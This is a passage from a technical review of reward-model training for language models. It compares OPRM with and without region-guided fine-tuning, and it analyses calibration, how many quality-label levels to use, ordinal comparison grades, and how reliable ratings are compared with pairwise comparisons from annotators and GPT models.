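| OPRM | 71.3 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 84.1 |
| OPRM with RgFT | 72.1 | 50.7 | 53.6 | 85.1 |
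| **With general data** | | | | |
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 86.0 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights | 75.3 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 87.2 |
| OPRM | 74.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 87.8 |
| OPRM with RgFT | 75.8 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

RgFT is best in every column, in both halves of the table.

The weights, which use the same labels, gave most of this benefit too. They improved the Bradley-Terry model's overall score by 0.7 points on role play only and 1.6 with the general data, while RgFT improved OPRM's by 1.1 and 2.1. With the general data, the weights improved results slightly more than RgFT did on pairs (1.5 points against 1.4) and on how often the top-scored response was good (2.2 against 1.7). RgFT did more to keep bad responses out of first place, with a gain of 3.2 points against 1.4.

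This is some evidence against the idea that labels help by fixing the level of the scores, because weights can't fix the level. They only change how much each pair counts in training, and much of the gain on role play may come from that. But every measure in the table again depends only on the order of responses to the same question, so the table wouldn't show an improvement in the level.

The row for random scores also shows the mix of labels in the test. A response picked at random is good 25.5% of the time and not bad 31.3% of the time. So, averaged over questions, about 69% of the responses are bad, 26% are good, and only about 6% are normal. This is close to a test with two labels, so it provides little evidence about whether the normal label is useful.

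It's also hard to tell how good the best result is. With RgFT and the general data, the top-scored response was still bad on 41% of questions. Because so many responses in the test were bad, some questions may have had no acceptable response, but the paper doesn't report how many questions this affected.

Chen and colleagues take the consistent gains as further evidence that label noise caused the mixed results on general data. But the two experiments also cover different kinds of conversation, and the role-play test, unlike the general benchmarks, uses good, normal and bad labels to define success. Training one model on expert labels and another on GPT-4o's labels for the same role-play responses would isolate the effect of noise.

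### Confidence that matches the labels

Chen and colleagues also ran their test of OPRM's confidence in the three labels on the version with RgFT. The test measures the expected calibration error on RewardBench responses. To calculate it, they sort predictions into ten groups by the model's confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on average in one group and right 80% of the time, that group's gap is 10 points.

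| 32B model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no reward training | 69.6 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| OPRM | 81.0 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| OPRM with RgFT | 90.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, is 100 minus the accuracy. This is the calibration error a model with that accuracy would have if its confidence were always 100%. A more accurate model has less room for overconfidence, so some of the fall in calibration error follows automatically from the rise in accuracy. Qwen2.5's calibration error is 88% of the value in the last column, OPRM's is 56% and RgFT's is 57%. Training on pairs made the model's confidence much more realistic, and adding labels then halved the calibration error, mainly by raising accuracy.

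The accuracies in this table appear to conflict with the main results. On the main RewardBench test, OPRM scores 91.3 without labels and 88.9 with them, but here it scores 81.0 without labels and 90.9 with them. This is probably because the main test measures how often the model picks the better of two responses, while the calibration test measures how often it gives a single response the right label. The paper calls both figures accuracy, and it concludes from the calibration table that RgFT "boosts ranking performance", although RgFT made the ranking worse on RewardBench.

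A model can easily get better at predicting labels while getting worse at ordering pairs, especially if it trains on labels like those in the test. GPT-4o produced most of the training labels and helped to verify the test labels. RgFT was therefore trained on many examples of how GPT-4o separates normal answers from good ones, while OPRM had only the description of the scale in its prompt. If GPT-4o rates a certain style of answer too highly, RgFT can learn to do the same, and the error will count as correct on the test.

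A fairer comparison would also use a few hundred labelled responses to fit two cut-points on OPRM's expected ratings, separating bad from normal and normal from good, and then test it on the rest. If that closed most of the gap, a developer could do without the 130,000 labelled pairs and calibrate the finished model instead. It would also be useful to test with labels from people who had never seen GPT-4o's scores.

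Calibration averaged over RewardBench can hide errors in its parts. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two equally common kinds of day. If it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about both. A reward model could likewise look calibrated on average while being overconfident about code and underconfident about chat. The labels had very different effects on those parts of RewardBench, so separate calibration figures for each would be useful.

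Reward models can also be calibrated on pairs, so that responses given an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. Thies and colleagues found that calibration of this general kind correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with reward models' benchmark accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested calibration only on the labels, so we don't know whether RgFT makes OPRM's win probabilities more or less reliable.

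### Scores for clearly good and clearly bad responses

The most direct test of the score level uses the 100 good and 100 bad responses mentioned earlier. Experts picked them based on instruction following, factual accuracy and helpfulness. OPRM without labels already put most of them on the correct side of 5. With RgFT, the scores moved toward the ends of the scale, with the good responses mostly between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3.

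The labels therefore align the scores with their intended meanings, so a score of 8 from RgFT corresponds to "good" as the prompt and the labels define it. It is less clear whether the scores also separate good responses from bad ones more accurately, because Chen and colleagues show the distributions as curves and don't count how many responses fall on the wrong side. If OPRM already sorts nearly all responses correctly with a cut-off at 5, moving the scores further apart makes them easier to read but doesn't correct many mistakes.

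The test also leaves out the difficult cases. It has no normal responses, and experts chose the others because they were clearly good or clearly bad. A developer who wants to reject bad responses needs to know what happens near the border, where a response might score 4 or 6.

The three prompts used earlier to compare OPRM with a Bradley-Terry model also show what the labels do to individual scores:

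| Answer | Correct? | OPRM | OPRM with RgFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle: 50 | yes | 7.04 | 8.06 |
| Rectangle: 250 | no | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Exponents: equal | yes, for positive x | 7.85 | 8.03 |
| Exponents: not equal | no | 3.84 | 2.05 |
| Grammar: options explained | yes | 8.08 | 8.81 |
| Grammar: shorter | yes | 6.76 | 8.14 |

With the labels, the gap between the lowest score for a correct answer and the highest score for a wrong one grew from 2.9 to 4.9 points. The gap between the two grammar answers shrank from 1.32 points to 0.67. Both answers are right, so a small gap seems reasonable, but it would also make it easier for the model to get their order wrong. This may be one way labels can improve the level of the scores while slightly damaging the ranking, though three hand-picked cases can't show how common it is.

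### Single runs, no reinforcement learning, and no replication so far

Most of the effects are about a point or less, and Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs for their accuracy figures, though they averaged their measurements of computing time over three runs. Training the same model again with a different random seed would show how much the scores vary by chance. The 72B model's strange programming score suggests that they might vary a lot.

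If a model's top-scored response is either good or not on each of 500 questions, the percentage has to be a multiple of 0.2. More than half of the role-play figures for top-scored and bottom-scored responses aren't, for example 49.3 and 54.1. The paper doesn't explain why. Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs after all, given partial credit for ties, or used slightly more or fewer questions.

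The researchers also never used OPRM to train a language model. They recommend it for reinforcement learning because it scores responses quickly, but a reward model that does well on fixed responses can still have weaknesses that a language model learns to exploit. The level of the scores might matter much more in reinforcement learning than on the benchmarks, and could either help or hurt training.

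The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. According to the conference abstract, the models, data and code will be released. ritzzai's collection on Hugging Face has the models but no dataset. The page for *OPRM-32B* showed five downloads in a month in spring 2026. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, but both versions are available, so other researchers could repeat the comparison on newer benchmarks or check the calibration of the win probabilities without training anything.

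## How the number of label levels affects the learned reward

Chen and colleagues used three quality labels in every experiment. They varied the boundaries between OPRM's regions but not the number of labels, so their results don't show whether three is a good number. The best evidence on this comes from the statistics of grouped measurements and from two studies of comparison grades.

### Labels, ratings and grades

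Three numbers are easy to mix up:

| | Usual number | What a larger number allows |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of the quality label | 3 | The annotator can draw finer distinctions between single responses |
| Ratings the reward model can output | 9 | The model can separate responses that have the same label |
| Comparison grades | often 7 | The annotator can state more exactly how far apart two responses are |

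The number of ratings matters even when the labels stay the same, as the gap between the two classifiers in the previous section showed. It also limits the number of labels. Region Tuning has to give two good responses different ratings within the good region, so each region needs at least two ratings. With only one, the chosen response could never be rated above the rejected one, and the loss would be infinite. Nine ratings therefore allow at most four labels, and the ten digits from 0 to 9 allow at most five.

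### How much a coarse label keeps

Suppose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An annotator judges quality perfectly but reports only which group each response belongs to, and a developer replaces each label with the average quality of its group. The variance of these averages, as a share of the original variance, measures how much information about quality the labels keep.

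With two labels, the best cut-point is 0. If φ is the density of the normal distribution, the average quality of the upper half is

2 ∫₀^∞ x φ(x) dx = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

and the average of the lower half is −0.80. Every response now has one of these two values, so their variance is 2/π, or about 0.64. The other 36% of the variance lies within the two groups, and the labels don't record it.

Cox (1957) posed the general problem of condensing measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for normal variables. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, set out the conditions for the best solution: the value of each group is the average of its members, and each cut-point lies halfway between the values of neighbouring groups.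 For a normal distribution, the average of a group between a and b has a closed form, which *PolarQuant* (2026) uses to compress the weights of language models:

average = (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (Φ(b) − Φ(a)),

where Φ(b) − Φ(a) is the share of responses in the group.

Solving these equations for three labels gives cut-points at −0.61 and 0.61. About 27% of responses are then bad, 46% normal and 27% good, with average qualities of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The labels keep 2 × 0.27 × 1.22², or about 81%, of the variance. The next table extends this to more levels and adds a uniform distribution, where L equal groups keep 1 − 1/L² of the variance. The last column gives the chance that two random responses from the normal distribution have the same label.

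| Levels | Kept, normal distribution | Kept, uniform distribution | Pairs with equal labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 89% | 36% |
| 4 | 88% | 94% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 96% | 23% |
| 7 | 96% | 98% | 17% |

For the normal distribution, a third level adds 17 percentage points, a fourth adds 7 and a fifth adds 4. The same percentages show how many exact scores a set of labels can replace when estimating the average quality of a large batch of responses. For example, 100 three-level labels are about as informative as 81 exact scores, provided the average is near the middle of the scale and the developer knows the cut-points.

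Researchers have also measured the loss in other ways. Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, mention earlier work on how well grouped data detect a trend or tell populations apart. Shaw, Huffman and Haviland (1987), in *Grouping Continuous Data in Discrete Intervals*, compared four distributions using the squared correlation between the original and grouped data, which equals the share of variance in the table. The loss depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, two labels lose almost nothing if the responses to a set of arithmetic questions are simply right or wrong.

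The exact cut-points matter less, as long as annotators use every level regularly. Splitting a normal distribution into three equal groups preserves 79% of its variance, against 81% for the best three-way split. But in Chen and colleagues' role-play test, about 69% of responses were bad, 6% normal and 26% good. If quality follows a normal distribution, these labels preserve only 61% of the variance, less than two labels that split the responses in half. Merging the rare normal label with good would lower the figure only to 58%.

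These percentages are all for labels without comparisons. Finer labels help partly by ordering responses that would get the same coarser label, but a preference pair already gives that order when both responses answer the same prompt. So the fourth and fifth levels probably help less than the table suggests when a developer also has comparisons. They could still help place responses to different prompts on one scale, which comparisons can't do.

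### Why finer comparison grades reduce noise

Developers sometimes collect more grades than they use. For Llama 3, Meta recorded four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but merged the top two and discarded pairs with the other two. Liu, Pan and colleagues (*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, 2024) argue that this wastes information. They convert each grade to a number z between 0 (the second response is clearly better) and 1 (the first is clearly better), and use z as the soft target in the loss given earlier.

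Liu and colleagues assume only one thing about annotators, which is that their grades are right on average. If 80% of people would prefer the first response, the average of z over many annotators must be 0.8, whichever scale they use. The researchers call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

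Here is how grades could average 0.8 on different scales, if annotators use only the two values nearest to 0.8:

| Scale | Possible grades and their probabilities | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels (0, 1) | 0 (0.2), 1 (0.8) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 (0.4), 1 (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 5 levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1) | 0.75 (0.8), 1 (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Exact share | 0.8 (1) | 0.8 | 0 |

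The loss is linear in z, so its expected value depends only on the average grade. With unlimited data, all four scales would therefore produce the same reward model. Finer grades help when data is limited, because each grade contains less random noise for the model to fit.

Liu and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the family satisfies

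true loss ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + √(log(1/δ)/n),

where n is the number of pairs. To see why finer grades lower the complexity term, start with a fine grade and round it randomly to a coarser scale, in a way that preserves its average. For any single model, the rounding doesn't change the expected loss. But complexity depends on whichever model fits best after each random draw, and the average of the best fits is at least as high as the best fit to the average. Rounding can therefore raise the complexity but never lower it.

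The theorem guarantees that any scale with unbiased grades does at least as well as two levels on this term of the bound. It doesn't establish how large the benefit is, or that there is one, since the complexities may be equal. For example, an annotator who uses only the two ends of a five-level scale gives no more information than one with two levels. The guarantee extends to five levels against three only if random rounding of the five-level grades could produce the three-level ones.

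The argument depends most on the assumption that grades stay unbiased when the scale changes. To make this more realistic, Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a definite value, but few annotators can know what 75% of people would prefer. Averaging grades also doesn't remove errors that annotators share, such as a liking for long answers.

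### Simulated grades with two, three and five levels

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues simulated annotators with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. It scored both responses in about 77,000 Skywork pairs, and the gap between the scores determined z. Most values of z were close to 1, which is more decisive than people's judgments in other datasets, so the researchers divided the gaps by 6.67 before converting them. They then drew random grades for each scale and trained two small language models as reward models. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

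| Grades | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| 3 levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact z | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On RewardBench, going from two label levels to three raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. The differences on held-out pairs are no larger than the variation between runs.

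The benefit of the third level also depends on the loss. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a hinge loss, which stops pushing two scores apart once the gap reaches a fixed size. Llama's RewardBench accuracy was 75.8 with two levels, 76.2 with three and 76.6 with five, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

The simulation also favors fine grades. When z is 0.65, the simulated annotator using two levels chooses the less preferred response 35% of the time. A person who has to choose a winner probably chooses less randomly than that, at least when one response is clearly better. And the simulated annotator uses five levels as reliably as two, so the experiment can't show whether people become less consistent when they have more options.

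Liu and colleagues also varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs. Llama scored 76.6 on RewardBench without ties and 77.5 when 75% of the pairs were tied. Gemma scored 83.2 without ties and 82.4 with 75% ties, and its best score was 84.9, with 25% ties. Both models scored below 50% when trained on ties alone, since a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score. The middle grade therefore seems useful for training, but only alongside pairs that have a winner.

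### From comparison grades to quality labels

A tie and a normal label are both middle options, but they contain different information. The two wrong answers to 17 × 24 could tie without either being normal, because a tie, like any other comparison grade, doesn't determine how high their scores are.

The argument about noise also applies to labels under a similar assumption. Suppose bad, normal and good have the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and annotators call a response with a true quality of 0.8 good 60% of the time and normal 40% of the time. The labels are then right on average, and finer labels have less variance, just as finer grades do.

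But an annotator with a firm idea of where good begins would label that response good every time. The average label is then 1 instead of 0.8, and collecting more labels from this annotator wouldn't correct it. Rounding to the nearest of three evenly spaced values can be off by up to 0.25, and rounding to the nearest of five by up to 0.125. For consistent annotators, finer labels therefore reduce a bias that remains even with unlimited data, which Liu and colleagues' theory assumes away. (Region Tuning avoids giving each label a single value, but it can't recover differences that the labels never recorded.)

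The experimental results generalize less well, so a third quality label may add more or less than 3.5 points on RewardBench. RewardBench also can't measure any effect on the level of the scores.

### Seven grades with learned cut-points

Soft targets need a number for every grade, which developers usually have to guess. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad et al.) instead learns the boundaries between grades. It applies the ordered logit model to the difference between two scores, with six cut-points that divide the possible differences into seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In the symmetric version, the cut-points for "worse" mirror those for "better", so only three need to be learned.

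When the cut-points are learned and every example already falls between the right ones, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. In the earlier example with cut-points at −1 and 2, the four quality labels add 1.24 to the loss when the scores are 3, 1, −2 and −3. Doubling the scores and cut-points lowers this to 0.42 without changing any response's label or place in the order. Because training can continue this way forever, Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squares of the cut-points. Without it, both cut-points and scores kept growing during training. A developer who learns cut-points for good, normal and bad would need a similar penalty, whereas OPRM's fixed scale avoids the problem.

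They compared three versions of their method with margins, weights and soft targets, using two datasets of human grades, three base models and two benchmarks. This gives twelve settings:

| Method | Average accuracy | Settings with the best average |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut-points, symmetric | 71.1 | 7 |
| Weights | 69.4 | 2 |
| Margins | 69.1 | 1 |
| Learned cut-points, separate penalty for each cut-point | 68.0 | 1 |
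| Learned cut-points, asymmetric | 67.6 | 0 |
| Soft targets | 66.8 | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but the other two did worse than simple weights or margins, so learning the cut-points isn't enough by itself. Each setting has only one training run. Soft targets came last, which raises doubts about Liu and colleagues' proposal, whose loss has the same form. The result doesn't refute their theory, though, because the theory requires the targets to match how many people prefer each response.

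Most of these comparisons use the same seven grades in different ways. The closest thing to a test of the number of levels is a comparison between the symmetric version and a Bradley-Terry model that ignores preference strength. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry model ordered 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the symmetric version 282, or 35% fewer. This suggests that people's grades contain useful information beyond which response won, but the loss changed along with the number of levels. The 282 errors also fit poorly with the main results. They imply 90.6% accuracy on 2,985 pairs, but the main table gives this method an average of 84.3%, and above 90% only on ordinary chat.

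Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When a model scores the wrong response higher, the error margin is the difference between the two scores. The mean error margin fell from 3.827 for the Bradley-Terry model to 0.501 for the symmetric version, and the largest fell from about 20 to about 2.5. They conclude that the model trained with graded data is much less confident when it is wrong.

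This conclusion doesn't follow from the margins alone, because the two models' scores may be on different scales. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 0.13 would lower its mean error margin to about 0.5 without changing any rankings. The penalty on the cut-points also keeps the symmetric version's scores small. A fair comparison would divide each model's error margins by the typical score gap on pairs it orders correctly.

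Afsharrad and colleagues compared learning the cut-points jointly with the reward model to fitting them after training, which they tried with three other methods. On 448 held-out pairs, the model with jointly learned cut-points predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best figures with cut-points fitted afterwards were 16.1% and 48.7%, and two of the three fitted models did worse than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven grades at random. But they fitted these cut-points to the training pairs, where the reward model had already learned to separate the responses, so the gaps there were probably larger than on new pairs. Fitting the cut-points on held-out pairs could work much better, so the result doesn't rule out calibrating OPRM with a few hundred labelled responses.

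### When a label is one level off

Afsharrad and colleagues also trained the symmetric version on deliberately corrupted grades. One kind of noise moved a grade one level up or down at random, without going past the ends of the scale. The other replaced it with a random grade. These are the average scores on RewardBench:

| Share of grades corrupted | One level up or down | Random grade |
|---|---|---|
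| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every grade by one level did no visible damage. With 25% random grades, the score fell by almost 4 points, although the paper describes this result as matching the clean baseline. (On RM-Bench it did match.)

The resistance to one-level errors on the seven-level scale doesn't show that training would tolerate annotators who often confuse normal with good. On this scale, moving "slightly better" down one level gives a tie, so the noise never reverses a preference. One level is also a small part of a seven-level scale. If all levels are equally common, the same noise preserves 80% of the variation in the original labels with seven levels, 64% with five and only 25% with three, measured by squared correlation. The figure is so low with three levels because the noise changes every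 normal label to good or bad.

Longer scales are not automatically better, because their levels are closer together and a small misjudgment is more likely to change the label. Whether a three-level or a seven-level label contains more information depends on how often annotators make such errors on each scale, and the experiment sets those error rates by hand.

### Choosing the number of levels

The usual case for a few coarse labels has three steps:

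1. Finer labels carry more information about quality.
2. Annotators apply finer labels less consistently.
3. The best number of levels therefore depends on how fast consistency falls and on what the labels cost.

The statistics of grouping support step 1 but show that the gains shrink quickly as levels are added. Liu and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern, with most of the benefit coming from the third level. Neither result tests step 2, because both assume annotators can use any scale equally well.

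Step 2 needs careful wording, because noise alone is no reason to use fewer levels. Suppose an annotator perceives a response's quality with some random error and then picks the label that fits. Let reliability be the squared correlation between perceived and true quality. With normal errors, and cut-points placed to suit the perceived quality, the label keeps

reliability × share kept by grouping

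of the variance in true quality. With a reliability of 0.6, three levels keep 49% and five keep 55%. Noise reduces both figures in the same proportion, so five levels are still better.

Fewer levels are better only if the longer scale makes the annotator's judgment less reliable. This could happen if extra options are tiring, or if annotators interpret "fairly good" differently. The formula gives the fall in reliability that would cancel the gain:

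| Change in levels | Fall in reliability that cancels the gain | Extra cost per label that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 21% | 27% |
| 3 to 4 | 8% | 9% |
| 3 to 5 | 12% | 14% |
| 5 to 7 | 4% | 4% |

For example, if reliability falls from 0.60 with three levels to below 0.53 with five, three levels are better. The last column covers the case where reliability stays the same and the developer would otherwise spend the money on more labels. In that case, if five-level labels take 20% longer, collecting more three-level labels is better. A third level is therefore worth adding even if consistency falls substantially, but going beyond five is worthwhile only if the extra options barely affect annotators.

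These thresholds apply when the developer chooses which question to ask. They don't apply to merging levels afterwards, because a coarse label made from a fine score can't contain more information about quality than the score did. Chen and colleagues' general labels come from averaged GPT-4o scores, so converting them to three levels discarded detail in the scores. The conversion may still help if a training method would otherwise treat small, meaningless differences in the scores as real, but a method that allows for noise could use the scores directly.

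Random errors can also restore some of the detail that coarse labels lose. If a response is only just good, several annotators with independent errors will split between good and normal, which shows it is near the border. A reward model can learn where the border is from many similar responses with one label each. The number of levels should therefore matter most when labels are scarce, or when annotators are so consistent that they all give a borderline response the same label.

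A direct test would randomly assign annotators to two, three, five or seven levels, have them label the same responses for the same total pay, and train a reward model on each set of labels. A cheaper experiment could start with HelpSteer2's five-level ratings, merge them into three levels and then two, and retrain each time. This would measure the information lost by merging levels, but not whether annotators are more consistent when they have fewer levels to choose from.

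Until someone runs such tests, three levels are a reasonable default when comparisons are also available, provided that annotators use the middle one. If only 6% of responses are normal, as in the role-play data, redefining the labels to split the large bad group in two may help more than adding a fourth label at the top.

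## How reliable coarse labels are

A quality label can set the level of a score only as accurately as its annotator judges quality. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label general data and human experts to label role-play data, and each method has its own weaknesses.

### How GPT-4o and six experts chose the labels

The general labels come from averaged GPT-4o scores and a manual check that relabeled wrong answers in mathematics and code as bad. Chen and colleagues don't report the score cutoffs they used to separate good, normal and bad.

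Averaging lets high scores on some criteria hide a failure on another. Suppose the scores run from 1 to 5, and a fluent answer to a history question contains an invented date. The answer might get 5 for following instructions, 4 for helpfulness and 1 for truthfulness. The average is 3.3, which probably counts as normal. The manual check would catch a wrong multiplication result such as 418, but it doesn't cover history. Converting the averages into labels also exaggerates some differences and erases others. If good starts at 3.7, averages of 3.6 and 3.7 get different labels, while 3.7 and 5 get the same one.

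For role play, six experts chose the labels directly. They considered whether a response stayed in character, moved the story forward, was well written and kept the user immersed. Chen and colleagues accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. They don't report how many experts judged each response, and the strength of the rule depends entirely on that number. This is how often experts who picked labels at random would pass:

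| Experts per response | All labels equally common | Labels as common as in the role-play test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 54% |
| 3 | 78% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 100% | 100% |

With four experts and only three labels, at least two experts always agree. With six, two could choose each label, and the rule would accept all three. The rule can therefore reject responses only if two or three experts judged each one. In that case it also removes contested responses, which are probably near the border between two labels. Normal borders both other labels, so it may lose the most responses. This could be one reason only about 6% of the test responses are normal, although Chen and colleagues don't report how many responses they dropped.

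### Contradictions in fewer than 0.1% of pairs

Chen and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen response had the lower label. They report that these pairs made up less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than 130 out of 130,000. They use this figure to defend the filter, since removing so few pairs can't hide much disagreement between annotators.

That defence is reasonable, but the figure is weak evidence that the labels are right. A labeller that called every response good would never contradict a preference, and neither would one that labelled every response a level too high but kept the order. The rate also depends on how many pairs have equal labels, because those pairs can't produce a contradiction. If 90% of pairs had equal labels, a rate of 0.1% across all pairs would be a rate of 1% among the pairs where a contradiction was possible.

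### Ratings and comparisons collected separately

Rates are much higher when researchers collect the two kinds of judgment independently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the language model Alpaca-7B write five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately picked the better response in pairs. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its preference changed.

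They also recruited 26 crowd workers. Thirteen rated 1,000 responses, and the other thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with four workers for each item. Unlike GPT-3.5, the workers who compared could call two responses equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and checked them against the direct comparisons:

| Ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5 |
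|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and direct comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, but most of these disagreements involve a tie. Only disagreements with opposite winners correspond to the contradictions that Chen and colleagues removed, and preference data contains only pairs with a winner. When the direct comparison produced a winner, the ratings favoured the other response in 21% of pairs for people and 17% for GPT-3.5, so these are the fairest figures to compare with 0.1%.

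Some of the disagreement between human ratings and comparisons arose because different people gave them. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. But GPT-3.5 was about as inconsistent, even though it did both tasks itself. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs in a smaller test.

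Seeing the other response seems to change the judgment itself. When the researchers collected ratings for two responses shown together, the results disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. In one example, the people comparing preferred a dense response and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense responses, so the direction may vary.)

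This inconsistency also affects how well a reward model appears to work. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and measured how much this raised Alpaca's win rate against an OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the gain was 11.2 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.3 with the rating-trained one. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A benchmark made of comparisons may therefore favour reward models trained on comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the small losses that labels caused on general benchmarks.

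### Why the labels rarely contradict the preferences

Chen and colleagues don't examine why their rate is so low, so any explanation is an inference. The coarse labels must account for part of it, because the difference between a rating of 8 and a rating of 7 disappears when both count as good.

Wang, Zhang and Choi's test of GPT-4o on RewardBench allows a rough estimate of this effect. GPT-4o's most likely ratings were 84.0% accurate, counting the 17% of ties as half right, so they contradicted the preference on 7.5% of pairs. If the ratings in every contradiction were one step apart, and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, about 1.9% of pairs would still have contradictory labels, because two of the eight steps cross a border between regions. That is nearly 20 times the reported maximum, which suggests that coarse labels alone aren't enough to make contradictions that rare.

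The preferences and labels probably also share a source. In the UltraFeedback part of the data, the preferences come from averaged GPT-4 scores, and the labels come from GPT-4o scores that Chen and colleagues collected by the same method. If both came from the same scores, they could never contradict each other, because the response with the higher average can't fall in a lower interval. Two related models scoring on similar criteria won't agree perfectly, but they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. An answer that both models overrate would have a high label and win most of its comparisons, so the preferences would seem to confirm the label.

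The choice of pairs may also help, because choosing the best of four responses in UltraFeedback and filtering the Skywork pairs should both leave fewer pairs that are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on this closeness. Bansal and colleagues likewise found larger rating gaps on pairs where ratings and comparisons agreed. The responses they studied all came from one model, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4, so many pairs were close.

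Chen and colleagues could test these explanations by reporting contradictions separately for UltraFeedback and Skywork, as a share of pairs whose responses have different labels. A low rate on human preferences would be much stronger evidence that the labels are reliable.

### People make fewer errors when they compare

It might seem that scores must be at least as informative as comparisons, since anyone can put scores in order. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted each person's numbers into comparisons, with a tie counting as half an error:

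| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
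| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

On every task, people made fewer errors and finished faster when comparing items than when scoring them. Converting each person's scores into comparisons cancels out any tendency to score generously, so generosity can't explain the difference. People seem to compare two items directly instead of scoring each one and checking which score is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also concludes that scores and comparisons contain different kinds of error.

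Comparing had a small advantage for taglines and search results, the tasks closest to judging a language model's response. These tasks have no right answer, so their "error" is how often people disagreed with each other. When people weren't comparing, they also had to give precise numbers, which is surely harder than choosing between good, normal and bad. The table therefore probably overstates the advantage of comparing over coarse labels.

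Shah and colleagues also worked out when comparing gives better estimates overall, since a comparison contains less information than a score. Let n be the number of judgments, d the number of items, and σ_s and σ_c the standard deviations of the noise in scores and comparisons. With enough data spread evenly over the items, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error per item is

- scoring: dσ_s²/n
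- comparing: between 0.0008κ dσ_c²/n and (5/κ²) dσ_c²/n

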